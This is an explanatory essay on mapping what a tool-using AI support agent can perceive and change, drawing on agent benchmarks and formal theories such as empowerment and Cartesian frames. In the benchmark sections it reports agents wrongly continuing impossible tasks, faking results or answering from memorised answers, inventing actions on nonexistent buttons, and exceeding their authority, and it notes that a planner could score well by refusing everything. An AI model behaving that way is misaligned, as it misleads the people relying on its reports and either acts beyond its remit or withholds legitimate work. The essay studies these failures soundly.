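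OpenAI ran the public games again with a harness that kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI says that a nearly full context window can slightly impair a model, which compaction would help with. But the published scores are for both changes together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from keeping old moves rather than old reasoning.

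OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC Prize reported 70.3% and 100%, as quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that the 100% run used a provider adapter.

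The adapter affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, far above its best score with the Standard harness at maximum effort. With the Standard harness, it scored higher at "none" (35.2%) than at low effort (17.5%). Perhaps a little reasoning that the harness discards is less useful than writing everything in visible notes, though ARC Prize offers no explanation.

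Both harnesses used the same games and permitted the same moves, and ARC Prize says the Standard one supplies all the information needed to solve each game. The harnesses differed in how much of its earlier observations and reasoning the model could use. A map of what an agent can perceive should therefore include its access to this history, as well as to databases and web pages.

ARC Prize has a reasonable defence of the Standard harness. The Decoder reports that it wants a setup without provider-specific settings so that comparisons between models are fair, and that it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. But a shop deciding what its support agent can do needs results from the harness it will actually use. The model also matters. Official scores rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in about four months, so a better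 model can make up for much of what a harness takes away.

### A map of the support agent

With the harness and tools fixed, the shop can draw up a first map:

| | The agent can change it | The agent cannot change it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can perceive it** | Whether a ticket is open or closed; what the shop has written to the customer; whether the shop's system lists a refund | When the customer wrote; what the customer ordered and paid; earlier complaints in other tickets |
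| **The agent cannot perceive it** | Whether the customer's problem is solved; whether a refund reaches the customer's bank account; whether a refund sets off a fraud check | Whether the kettle got wet; whether other kettles from the same batch leak; what customers who never write in think |

Some of these placements are rough. Customers often write back to say that a problem is solved, which gives the agent some evidence, but many say nothing and a few are mistaken. The entry about refunds in the shop's system is also uncertain, because a tool might return "refund issued" when the money has moved or when the payment system has only accepted the request. The table is a set of hypotheses that the shop can test, like Uexküll's list for the tick.

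### Taking tools away

Griffin and Galambos plugged bats' ears to find out what the bats rely on. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, similarly removed tools from software agents. They started from 2,327 tasks in four existing benchmarks, choosing tasks that come with a fixed list of tools. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt the tasks and recorded which tools each model used when it succeeded.

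If one successful run uses tools A, B and C and another uses A, C and D, the runs share A and C. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that tools shared by all the successful runs are probably indispensable, so they removed those. In symbols, if S₁ to Sₖ are the sets of tools in the successful runs and T is the full list, they removed

C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ

and left the agent with T \ C, meaning everything in T that isn't in C. This gave them 1,036 tasks that should have become impossible.

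Two annotators checked 283 of these tasks and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible. Eight of the other 15 could still be done with a remaining tool. For example, an agent that loses its dictionary can still use a search engine. In two more, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have provided. The annotators gave no clear reason for the last five. Von Frisch ran into the same problem when he hid the sun from his bees, because they could still navigate by the blue sky.

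Cheng and colleagues then gave the 1,036 tasks to nine models. They instructed each model to decide first whether its tools were sufficient, to reply with a stop message if they weren't, and not to use workarounds or answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.5 did best, but still wrongly continued on 23.5% of the tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, did so on 73.9%. These figures are averages over the four benchmarks, and results varied widely between them. On τ-bench, where agents deal with retail and airline customers over many turns, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 99.1% of the impossible tasks.

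Success on the original tasks was a poor predictor of whether a model would stop when a task was impossible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of the original tasks than any other model, 59.6% on average, but wrongly continued on 54.6% of the impossible ones.

The comparison with a bat is imperfect because a bat with plugged ears has lost information, while these agents could still see the list of tools they had left. An agent that went ahead with a payment task without a payment tool could see that the tool was missing but didn't conclude that it couldn't make the payment. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how agents use information than of what they can perceive. Removing a tool can also take away both a way to act and a way to observe. Without its refund tool, the support agent could no longer pay anyone, and it would also lose the tool's report on whether a payment had gone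 through.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that some models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks. In 91 of the 100 continuations they examined, the model gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They describe such cases as correctly completed tasks, but their counts of correct completions are identical to their counts of wrong continuations (223 for GPT-5.5, for example), so the counts can't be used to tell how many answers were right.

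They also tried pairs of models, in which a *planner* breaks the task down and identifies the tools it needs before an *executor* does the work. The paper's introduction says that this reduced the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%. Both figures are averages over the four benchmarks for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not averages over models. Its rate was 54.6% working alone and 17.5% with GPT-5.5 planning for it.

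In the full results, all eight pairs wrongly continued less often than any model alone, with rates from 2.6% to 19.6%. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B wrongly continued on 57.8% of tasks by itself, but on only 2.6% and 4.1% in the two pairs where it was the planner. As on ARC-AGI-3, the same model gave very different results in a different arrangement.

However, the researchers ran the pairs only on impossible tasks, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 0%, the best possible score. The results therefore don't show whether Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had become good at spotting missing tools or just quick to refuse.

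### Noticing an obstacle and acting on it

Chen and colleagues guarded against that problem by testing agents on both solvable and blocked tasks. They took solvable tasks from two benchmarks, one at a command line and one in online retail, and made blocked versions of them. Some versions lacked something the task needed, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. Others had contradictory or incomplete requirements. The hardest were *traps*, in which the obstacle became apparent only after the agent had started work.

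To meet the strict standard on a blocked task, an agent had to identify the true obstacle, avoid faking a result, formally abandon the task and give the correct reason. On the 64 blocked command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 (84%) but met the standard in only 26 (41%).

In 28 tasks, then, the agent named the obstacle and still failed, much as von Hess's bees presumably detected the blue paper but flew towards the light anyway. Some of these failures may not have been serious, because abandoning a task meant writing a particular file, and an agent that stopped sensibly without writing it would have counted as a failure. But the gap is large enough that a shop shouldn't assume its agent will act on a problem just because the agent has mentioned it.

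Some agents respond to an obstacle by inventing a way past it. Zhang and colleagues stopped agents just before a decision, gave models the saved text and asked for the next action. When the goal was unachievable, for instance because the page lacked the necessary button, models often tried to click one that wasn't there. For such goals, the rate of invented or unfounded actions was 59% for GPT-4o, 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are approximate because another model marked the actions, and it agreed with human markers on only about 76% of a sample. Newer models have since superseded all three.

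GPT-5.5 is also out of date, since OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and the models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The drop from 48% to 0% in OpenAI's own test of impossible tasks suggests that newer models may handle obstacles better. But that test counted how often a model exceeded its authority, and a model can stay within its authority while working pointlessly on a task it can't finish.

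Chen and colleagues also tried to close the gap by changing only the harness, not the model. A search program generated changes to the prompts, control flow and stopping rules, then tested them and kept the best version. Over eight rounds, the share of blocked command-line tasks on which the agent met the strict standard rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. On the retail tasks it rose from 42.2% to 60.9%.

These gains were on the same tasks that the program had used to choose the harness. On 32 new blocked retail tasks, the agent met the standard on eight with the original harness and eight with the improved one. It also completed only nine of 32 solvable tasks with the improved harness, down from 19 with the original. A separate search that also rewarded solving tasks found a harness with which the agent still completed 19 solvable tasks and met the standard on ten blocked ones. Each task was run only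 once per harness, so the two extra successes could easily be luck. The agent didn't deal properly with any of the 11 new traps under any of the three harnesses, even by a looser standard that didn't require the right reason. There is no full test on new blocked tasks for the command line, where the gain had looked best.

A harness can clearly change how an agent responds to obstacles it met during tuning, but there is little evidence yet that it helps with unfamiliar ones. The traps are the most worrying, because people often find out that a real customer's problem can't be fixed only after they have started working on it.

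In a further experiment, the harness inspected the environment and wrote the file abandoning the task. A simple check for the file would have credited the agent on 53 of the 64 tasks, although the agent had written none of the files. Chen and colleagues gave no credit for these files, which makes sense if the aim is to measure the model's judgement. A shop mapping its own system might reasonably count them, because if the harness can detect a missing record and stop the work, so can the combined system, even if the model never receives that information.

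In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked the agent how likely each task was to be feasible. Given one solvable and one blocked retail task from the new set, the agent with the original harness rated the solvable one as more likely to be feasible about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the harness that the search had tuned for blocked tasks, this rose to 86%. But with that same harness, the agent completed only nine of 32 solvable tasks. Asking an agent what it can and can't do is worthwhile and takes much less work than observing what it does, but it can't replace observation.

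### Changing one fact

When von Frisch turned a polarising sheet above his bees, their dances turned with it. The equivalent for an agent is a *paired-state test*. The experimenter prepares two copies of the agent's world that differ in one fact, gives the agent the same instructions in both, and checks whether it behaves differently.

The kettle shop could test whether its agent can tell that a refund has reached a customer by running the agent in two copies of the shop's systems. The customer's bank has accepted the money in one copy and sent it back in the other. In both, the same customer writes in to ask whether the refund has gone through. Order numbers, dates and file names have to match across the copies, or the agent might respond to a difference in one of those, as the horse Clever Hans responded to cues from his questioners.

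The shop should run each copy many times, because an agent can give different answers to the same input. If the agent says yes in 18 of 20 runs when the bank has accepted the money and in four of 20 when it hasn't, it can almost certainly tell the difference. A smaller gap could be due to chance. An agent that says yes half the time in both cases will produce a gap of seven or more about 4% of the time.

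A clear difference in behaviour shows that information about the refund reached the agent and that the agent used it. If there is no difference, the shop can check the logs for a reason. The model may have received the same text in both copies, which would give it no basis for answering differently. The agent may still have had a way to find out, such as asking the customer to check the account, so the shop should repeat the test with an instruction to investigate. If the texts still match after a thorough attempt, the agent probably can't find out about the refund with those tools.

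If the texts differ but the behaviour stays the same, the agent received the information but ignored it or had no reason to act on it. Von Frisch gave his bees a reason by putting sugar water on the blue paper. The shop can give the agent one by telling it to issue a new refund only if the first one failed.

Existing benchmarks come close to this test. Chen and colleagues pair solvable tasks with blocked ones, but some of their blocked versions change the request instead of the environment, and an agent can spot a contradictory request without checking its environment. Zhang and colleagues made some of their test cases by having a model rewrite only what the agent observed. This isolates how the agent uses a fact it has received, but doesn't test whether databases, tools or summaries would have lost that fact before it reached the agent.

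It can help to test changes to both the world and the text. Suppose the agent responds when a tester writes "refund returned by bank" directly into the ticket, but not when the bank really returns the money. Then the model can handle the fact, but an earlier layer isn't passing it on. The shop should fix the ticket system before it spends money on a better model.

The same approach works for the agent's actions. The tester starts with two identical copies of the shop, issues a refund through the agent's tool in one, and does nothing in the other. The tester then compares the copies without using the agent's tools, by examining bank records, fraud checks and the accounts team's queue. Any difference that doesn't appear in anything the agent can read is an unperceived effect. For example, the tester might find that every refund over £50 freezes the customer's account for a day.

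## Can an agent's reach be defined mathematically?

The kettle shop's map sorted facts by whether the agent can perceive them and whether it can change them, but some entries were guesses. We can answer such questions exactly with mathematics if we first write down every state the world can be in. Ay and Löhr define which states an agent can tell apart. A quantity called *empowerment* measures how much the agent can influence its own later observations, and *Cartesian frames* describe which facts it can bring about or respond to. A toy version of the support agent is small enough that we can apply all three by hand.

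The toy world has three yes/no facts, and so 2³ = 8 possible states:

- s: the customer's problem is solved
- r: the agent's screen says that it is solved
- u: the bank has charged the merchant who supplied the kettle

The agent sees only r. It can wait, which changes nothing. It can ask the customer, whose truthful answer appears on the screen, so "ask" sets r to s. Or it can use "refund", which makes the bank charge the merchant, or cancel the charge if there already is one, and so flips u. The refund tool reports nothing back.

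### Sorting states into classes

Two states are in the same class if the agent cannot tell them apart. An agent that only looks at its screen has two classes of four states each, one for each message the screen can show. Ay and Löhr call a set of states a *distinction* if knowing the class is enough to know whether the world's state is in that set. For this agent, "the screen shows 'solved'" is a distinction, but "the problem is solved" isn't, because each class contains both solved and unsolved states.

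An agent that can tell whether A is true can also tell whether A is false, and if it can also tell whether B is true, it can tell whether at least one of the two is true. Mathematicians call a collection of sets with these properties a *sigma-algebra*, provided the "at least one" rule also holds for infinite lists. In a finite world, the sigma-algebra contains the same information as the classes, because every distinction is a union of some of them. Two classes give 2² = 4 distinctions, including two trivial ones, the set of all states and the empty set. In an infinite world, the classes alone can lose information, so Ay and Löhr work with the sigma-algebra.

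What the screen shows now is only the start, because the agent can act and look again. So take each distinction already on the list and each action, and add the set of states from which that action would lead into the distinction. If α_a(w) is the state that action a produces from state w, then for every set B on the list, add

{w : α_a(w) ∈ B}

and repeat until nothing new appears. (If actions have random results, the probability of landing in B takes the place of a plain yes or no.)

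In the toy world, "ask" leads to a screen showing "solved" exactly when the problem is solved. This adds s to the list and splits the two classes into four, one for each combination of s and r. "Wait" and "refund" don't change the screen, so they add nothing. In the next round, no action reveals anything further, and the procedure stops. The agent can now make 2⁴ = 16 distinctions, out of the 2⁸ = 256 available to an observer who could see all eight states.

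The new action lets the agent perceive more, even though its sensor stayed the same. The screen still shows a single yes or no, but the agent can now use it to learn about the customer.

Each of the four classes still contains two states, which differ only in u. "Refund" changes u every time but never moves the world to another class. Formally, an action has an *unperceived effect* when the state it produces differs from the state that waiting would have produced, but both are in the same class. The definition uses waiting for comparison because real worlds also change by themselves. The shop's test with two copies of its systems makes the same comparison.

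### The observer's list and the agent's list

That procedure requires knowing what every action does to the world, which the agent usually doesn't know. Ay and Löhr therefore treat the result as an external observer's description of the agent, which they write W_ext, and define another sigma-algebra, W_int, from sensor readings alone. Two states are equivalent for W_int if every possible sequence of actions would produce the same readings with the same probabilities from either state.

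W_int never contains a distinction that W_ext lacks. In the toy world the two are identical, as they are in any finite world without randomness. Ay and Löhr give a small random world in which they differ. The agent can only watch a display that shows 0 or 1:

| State | What the display shows | Where the world goes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, by a fair coin flip | 2 or 3, with equal chance |
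| 2 | always 0 | 4 |
| 3 | always 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, by a fair coin flip | stays at 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, by a fair coin flip | stays at 5 |

From state 1, the next number is randomly determined one step before the display shows it, while from state 4 it is determined only as it appears. The agent sees a sequence of fair coin flips either way, so W_int puts states 1, 4 and 5 in one class. W_ext separates state 1 from states 4 and 5, because an observer who knows how the system works can tell the difference.

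Armstrong (2018) gives a much more general result of this kind in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*. Over any finite number of turns, an agent in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) cannot distinguish it from a deterministic environment with a random starting state.

Ay and Löhr choose W_int, the smaller of the two, as their definition of the Umwelt. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the agent can always model the world using only the distinctions in W_int and still predict every reading correctly. Such a model can be wrong about anything the agent can't observe. For example, the support agent in the toy world could believe that merchants don't exist and never see anything on its screen that contradicts this.

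The shop's paired-state test checks this equivalence, but only for the sequences of actions that the agent tries.

A definition based on sensor readings gives perception priority over action. Ay and Löhr conclude that a "blind actor", which can act but has no sensors, has no Umwelt, whereas a passive observer can have one. They consider combining the perceptual and effector worlds, as Uexküll had, but object that a blind actor's effects appear only in distinctions that someone else makes. Taking only the overlap between the two worlds would be no better, since a passive observer would then have no Umwelt either.

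This definition is reasonable for describing the world from the agent's side, but it doesn't suit a merchant who wants to know what the agent might do to him, because u falls outside the Umwelt. A shop that used it would have to list the agent's effects separately.

### What the agent can know without perceiving it

AI researchers usually model an agent like this one as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define one by its states, actions, possible observations and rewards, together with two sets of probabilities: T(w, a, w′), the chance that action a leads from state w to state w′, and O(w′, a, o), the chance of then observing o. The agent keeps a *belief state* b, which assigns a probability to every state, and updates it after each action and observation:

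b′(w′) = O(w′, a, o) × Σ_w T(w, a, w′) b(w) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum runs over all the states the world might have been in, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the support agent is 90% sure that the bank has not charged the merchant. After one "refund" it should be 90% sure that the bank has, because in T, "refund" flips u. No observation will change that 90%. So an agent with a correct model can know about an effect that it can't perceive, but it can never discover that its starting belief was wrong.

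Kaelbling and colleagues also don't distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. "Ask", for example, reveals s by overwriting the screen.

Computer scientists have their own versions of the two sigma-algebras. *Trace equivalence*, like W_int, depends only on the probabilities of observation sequences, while *bisimulation*, like W_ext, also depends on which states lead where. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup find that the relationship between the two depends on how much of the state the agent can observe.

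### Empowerment

The classes don't measure how much influence the agent has. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that treats the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing actions and receives it through its own sensor. Its empowerment is the greatest amount of information that it could send this way:

empowerment = max I(Aⁿ; Y)

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and Y is the sensor reading after the last one. I is *mutual information*, the average number of bits the reading provides about the actions. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over action sequences, so the result measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

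In the toy world, the agent's empowerment over a single action is one bit if r and s differ. Asking then changes the screen, while waiting and refunding don't, so the screen afterwards shows whether the agent asked. If r and s agree, no action changes the screen, so the agent's empowerment is zero.

"Refund" adds nothing in either case, as long as the agent can also wait. If "ask" and "refund" were its only actions, it would need "refund" as a way of not asking. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating actions that have the same effect on the sensor as one logical action, so for this agent, charging a merchant and doing nothing count as one.

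The figures change if the sensor reading covers more than the final moment. Suppose the agent takes three actions and keeps all three readings. When r and s differ, it can ask at the first step, the second, the third or never, and each choice leaves a different record. That gives four possible messages, or two bits.

The figures also depend on who calculates them. Only somebody who can compare r with s knows whether the one-step figure is one bit or zero. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, distinguish this "objective" version from a "subjective" one that uses only the agent's own sensor readings. Suppose the agent sees the screen but thinks the problem is equally likely to be solved or unsolved. It then expects asking to change the screen half the time and waiting never to change it. The capacity of that channel is log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits. If the calculation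 ignores even the current screen and treats all eight states as equally likely, the result is zero, because the agent's action doesn't affect the probability that the later screen shows "solved".

Klyubin and colleagues deliberately excluded effects the agent does not perceive. In their example, a neurosurgeon notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, you will never know you have this control, so they don't count it. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), an introduction that traces the concept to Uexküll's Umwelt, goes further and equates zero empowerment with the agent's death. By that standard, the support agent has zero empowerment and counts as dead whenever its screen is correct, even though it can still charge merchants.

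Some recent work measures influence on the world itself. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses future world states and lets the person whose empowerment it measures react to events along the way. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) allows either the full state or a chosen part of it. Both papers present the full-state version as the original, but the 2005 paper measures influence at the agent's sensor. The difference is large for the support agent. When r and s differ, "wait", "ask" and "refund" lead to three different states, giving log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When r and s agree, "refund" alone still gives one bit.

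Subtracting the sensor version from the full-state version gives a rough measure of the influence the agent doesn't perceive. The difference is 0.58 bits when r and s differ and one bit when they agree. It doesn't measure harm, because charging a merchant £5 and charging him £5,000 both count as one bit if each is a single yes/no fact.

### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) starts from the agent's options and does not assume that the agent has a sensor. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a rule that gives the resulting world a·e when the agent takes option a in environment e. A small frame can be written as a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment.

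Let the worlds record only whether the problem is solved and whether the agent made a refund:

| | Problem solved | Problem not solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Refund** | solved, refund | unsolved, refund |
| **No refund** | solved, no refund | unsolved, no refund |
| **Refund only if unsolved** | solved, no refund | unsolved, refund |
| **Refund only if solved** | solved, refund | unsolved, no refund |

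An agent that can't ask the customer has only the top two rows. One that can ask has all four.

A fact is a set of worlds, and Garrabrant defines what an agent can do about it as follows:

- A fact is *ensurable* if in at least one row it is true in every world.
- A fact is *preventable* if in at least one row it is false in every world.
- A fact is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.
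- A fact is *observable* if, for any two options a and b, the agent also has an option that gives the same result as a where the fact is true and the same result as b where it is false.

In this sense, an agent can observe a fact if it can make any choice depend on that fact. With only the top two rows, the agent controls whether it makes a refund but can't observe whether the problem is solved, because it can't refund only the unsolved cases. With all four rows, it can observe this, and it also gains control over whether a customer gets a refund exactly when the problem is unsolved. The third row ensures this and the fourth prevents it. The added perception therefore expands what the agent can control, whereas in the eight-state example a new action expanded what it could perceive.

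The table records whether the agent made a refund, rather than u, because "Refund" only flips u. Whether the merchant ends up with a charge depends on u's earlier value, so no row guarantees or rules out a charge. The final value of u is therefore not controllable, even though every refund changes it, and it isn't observable either.

No fact can be both controllable and observable if there is at least one possible environment. Suppose an agent could observe whether it makes a refund. It would then need an option that does what "no refund" does if it makes a refund, and what "refund" does if it doesn't. Under that option, the agent would make a refund exactly when it didn't make one, so the option can't exist. The same argument applies to any fact that the agent's choice can alter in at least one environment. This includes every controllable fact, since the agent's choice can alter those in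 all environments.

This looks like bad news for the shop's map, which has a cell for facts that the agent can both perceive and change, such as whether a ticket is open. But the map doesn't mention times. The agent can observe whether the ticket was open at nine o'clock and control whether it is open at ten, and those are different facts. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes the theorem as a hint of an arrow of time, in which the facts an agent observes come before the ones it controls. The theorem is correct, but it uses "observe" in a narrower sense than the one in which an agent sees its own refund on a screen a minute later. (Engineers, who speak of monitored and controlled variables, happily let a system read a quantity that it also sets.)

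The definitions are also very strict. If we add a column in which the payment system and everything else are down, every option in that column leads to the same world. The agent then can't prevent any fact that is true in that world or ensure any fact that is false in it, so it controls nothing. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives a similar example, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, and gets around the problem by considering what the agent controls assuming there is no meteor. A shop would have to make assumptions like that constantly, because real refunds sometimes fail.

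Adding an option can even make an observable fact unobservable. Suppose the agent can now send a replacement kettle, which always solves the problem. The right-hand column then contains a world where the problem is solved, so "the problem is solved" stops being observable. This can't happen under Ay and Löhr's definition, because a new action can split classes but never merge them. The two approaches agree again if the shop replaces "the problem is solved" with two facts, one about the moment the customer wrote and one about the moment the ticket closed.

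### The list of states and the boundary

The analysis so far depends on a list of eight states that someone made up. Kaelbling and colleagues state that their planning problem assumes a complete and correct model of how the world works, and they consider the need to list states one by one a weakness of their methods. A support system with only 100 independent yes/no facts has about 10³⁰ states. Better notation can shorten such a list, but the list will still omit any fact that nobody thought to include.

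Decision theorists call this the problem of small worlds, which *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) traces to the statistician Leonard Savage. People reason about a simplified world whose states they know, and the best act in that world may not be the best in the larger one. Garrabrant and his coauthors hope that frames will help, because they provide a way to move between coarse and detailed descriptions of the same situation, but someone still has to have the detailed description.

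The definitions also need a fixed boundary between agent and world, but a tool-using agent has no built-in boundary. If a harness saves the model's notes to a file, the file could be part of the agent's memory or part of the world. If it is part of the world, writing a note is an action and reading it back is an observation. An agent that writes itself a new program mid-task adds to its own set of actions. Frames handle this better than the other approaches because the boundary is explicitly a choice, and the same set of worlds can have many frames. Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) redefines observation so that the agent's options are a way of dividing up the set of possibilities, which makes the agent part of the world but still requires starting with that set.

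A shop could avoid some of this by listing only the facts it cares about and working out the classes for those. The result would be exact for the listed facts but wouldn't cover anything else. In the eight-state world, if a refund freezes the customer's account, the freeze doesn't even count as an unperceived effect, because the account isn't on the list.

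## Which goals can an agent with given inputs and outputs carry out?

Software engineers were working on this question long before anyone gave tools to a language model. A program that controls an aircraft or a nuclear reactor has a fixed set of sensors and actuators, and its developers need to know which requirements it can meet with them. Their methods start from the facts that the goal mentions and don't need a list of every state the world can be in, so they are much easier to apply to a real system than the mathematics used for the eight-state kettle shop.

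### Requirements are about the world

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) separates the *machine* (a computer and the program developers write for it) from its *environment* (the part of the world where customers will judge the results). Someone who orders a lift wants it to come when a passenger presses the button, and could explain this without mentioning a computer. But the program deals directly only with *shared phenomena*, the events and states that belong to both the machine and the environment. In a lift these include switching on the motor and the signal from a sensor at each floor, but not a passenger who gives up waiting and leaves.

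Jackson's *Software Requirements & Specifications* (1995) uses the term *application domain* for the parts of the world that affect a machine and that the machine affects. This is very close to Uexküll's definition of an Umwelt.

A lift program can bring about things beyond its shared phenomena because the rest of the lift behaves in known ways. In Jackson's example, the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. So a program that switches off the motor when the sensor comes on will stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, although it never measures the car's position at that moment. Jackson writes the general pattern as

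E, S ⊢ R

Here E describes how the environment behaves whatever the machine does, S describes what the machine does where it meets the environment, and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S. If E is false, the machine can satisfy S and still not achieve R.

Some requirements don't follow from any S. Suppose the lift's owner wants it to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift can't identify who pressed a button or who left, so no program can do this unless the owner changes the lift.

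*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives three rules for a specification that programmers can implement directly. The specification may mention only phenomena that the machine shares with its environment, it may constrain only those that the machine controls, and it may not depend on the future. The paper's example is a turnstile at a zoo, where the first requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The machine receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the turnstile. It gets no signal when somebody enters, and it can't make anyone pay. But visitors have to push the barrier before they can enter, and they can't push it while it is locked, so the machine can enforce the requirement by controlling the lock.

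The zoo also wants everyone who has paid to be able to enter. No machine can guarantee this, because a police cordon or a slow visitor at the front of the queue could block the way. Jackson and Zave therefore require only that the machine itself not stop anyone who has paid from entering.

### Four variables

Engineers who build control systems make a similar division with the *four-variable model*, which Parnas and Madey set out in its standard form. Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum (2015), in *Implementability of requirements in the four-variable model*, trace its use back to 1978, when the US Naval Research Laboratory was specifying flight software for the Navy's A-7 aircraft. Engineers later used it to redesign the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear power plant in Canada. The table applies its four kinds of variable to a reactor and to the kettle shop's support agent:

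| | Reactor shutdown system | Support agent issuing a refund |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitored variable** (a quantity in the world that the system measures) | Pressure in the reactor | Whether the customer has already had a refund |
| **Input variable** (what reaches the software) | A whole number in the computer's memory | The text that the ticket tool returns |
| **Output variable** (what the software sets) | "True" or "false" | The refund request that the model writes |
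| **Controlled variable** (a quantity in the world that the system changes) | Whether the reactor shuts down | Whether money leaves the shop's account |

A requirement relates the monitored variables to the controlled ones, but the software relates only inputs to outputs. For example, a requirement might be that the reactor shut down above a certain pressure. Sensors connect the world to the software's inputs, and actuators connect its outputs to the world. If we treat the language model as the software, its harness and tools belong with the sensors and actuators, and a fault in them can prevent the requirement from being met whatever the model does.

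### Five reasons why an agent can't carry out a goal

In *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (2002), Letier and van Lamsweerde defined exactly when an agent can carry out a goal. They use "agent" for any active part of a system, including a program, a sensor or a person. Each agent has a list of variables it monitors and a list it controls. A goal is a set of acceptable histories of the world. An agent can *realise* a goal if some rule for choosing its next controlled values, based only on what it has monitored and controlled so far, produces exactly the histories the goal allows.

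They prove that an agent cannot realise a goal if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- *Lack of monitorability*: the goal depends on a variable that the agent neither monitors nor controls.
- *Lack of controllability*: the goal constrains a variable that the agent doesn't control.
- *Reference to the future*: what the agent must do now depends on something that hasn't happened yet.
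- *External unachievability*: circumstances outside the agent's control can make the goal impossible.
- *Unbounded achievement*: the agent can postpone the goal for ever without breaking it at any particular moment.

Jackson and Zave's three rules largely overlap with the first three conditions. The theorem adds the other two and shows that the list is complete, so a designer who has ruled out all five knows that a suitable rule exists.

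An agent may be unable to carry out a goal for several reasons at once. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's example, an ambulance service must respond to every urgent call within three minutes by mobilising an available ambulance that can reach the scene within 11 minutes. The dispatching software can't monitor where the incident or the ambulances really are, and it doesn't control the ambulances, because their crews do. And if every nearby ambulance is busy, nobody can meet the goal.

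References to the future can be harder to notice. To keep a railway crossing's gate open whenever no train will arrive in the next few minutes, the controller would have to predict when trains will arrive. A sensor further up the line would help, together with an assumption about how fast trains travel. Even "the doors are closed while the train is moving" has a milder form of this problem. A controller that reacts to movement always reacts slightly late, so it can't ensure that the doors are closed at every instant the train is moving.

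A goal has the problem of unbounded achievement when it only requires something to happen "eventually". If the shop tells its agent to answer every customer eventually, the agent hasn't failed even after a customer has waited a year. The shop can solve this by setting a deadline.

### The pump that is always on

Letier and van Lamsweerde also discuss a mine where a pump has to be on whenever the water is high. A controller that can switch the pump on and off but can't detect the water level could satisfy this goal by leaving the pump on all the time. They don't count this as realising the goal, because the goal allows the pump to be off when the water is low, and this controller could never safely turn it off. This is why their definition requires the agent to be able to produce every history the goal allows and no others.

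The definition is about what the agent could do. A controller with a working water sensor could realise the goal but might still leave the pump on all day, which the goal permits. Letier and van Lamsweerde accept this because an agent often has other goals that restrict it further. An owner who doesn't want to waste electricity needs a second goal, such as switching the pump off when the water is low.

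AI agents can overdo things in the same way. For example, a planner like those in Cheng and colleagues' test could refuse every task, which would satisfy the goal of never attempting an impossible one.

### From the runway to the wheels

When an agent can't monitor something, designers often look for a related variable that it can monitor. Letier and van Lamsweerde show how this works with an aircraft's thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow it down after landing. They start from a simplified goal:

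moving on the runway ⇒ reverse thrust enabled in the next state

The autopilot can't tell whether the aircraft is moving on the runway. If the wheels turn when it is, and only then, the designers can replace the goal with another:

wheels turning ⇒ reverse thrust enabled in the next state

The autopilot can't monitor the wheels directly, but it can share the job with a sensor. The sensor must send the autopilot a pulse exactly when the wheels are turning, and the autopilot must enable reverse thrust when it receives one. The autopilot can carry out its part because it receives the pulse and controls reverse thrust.

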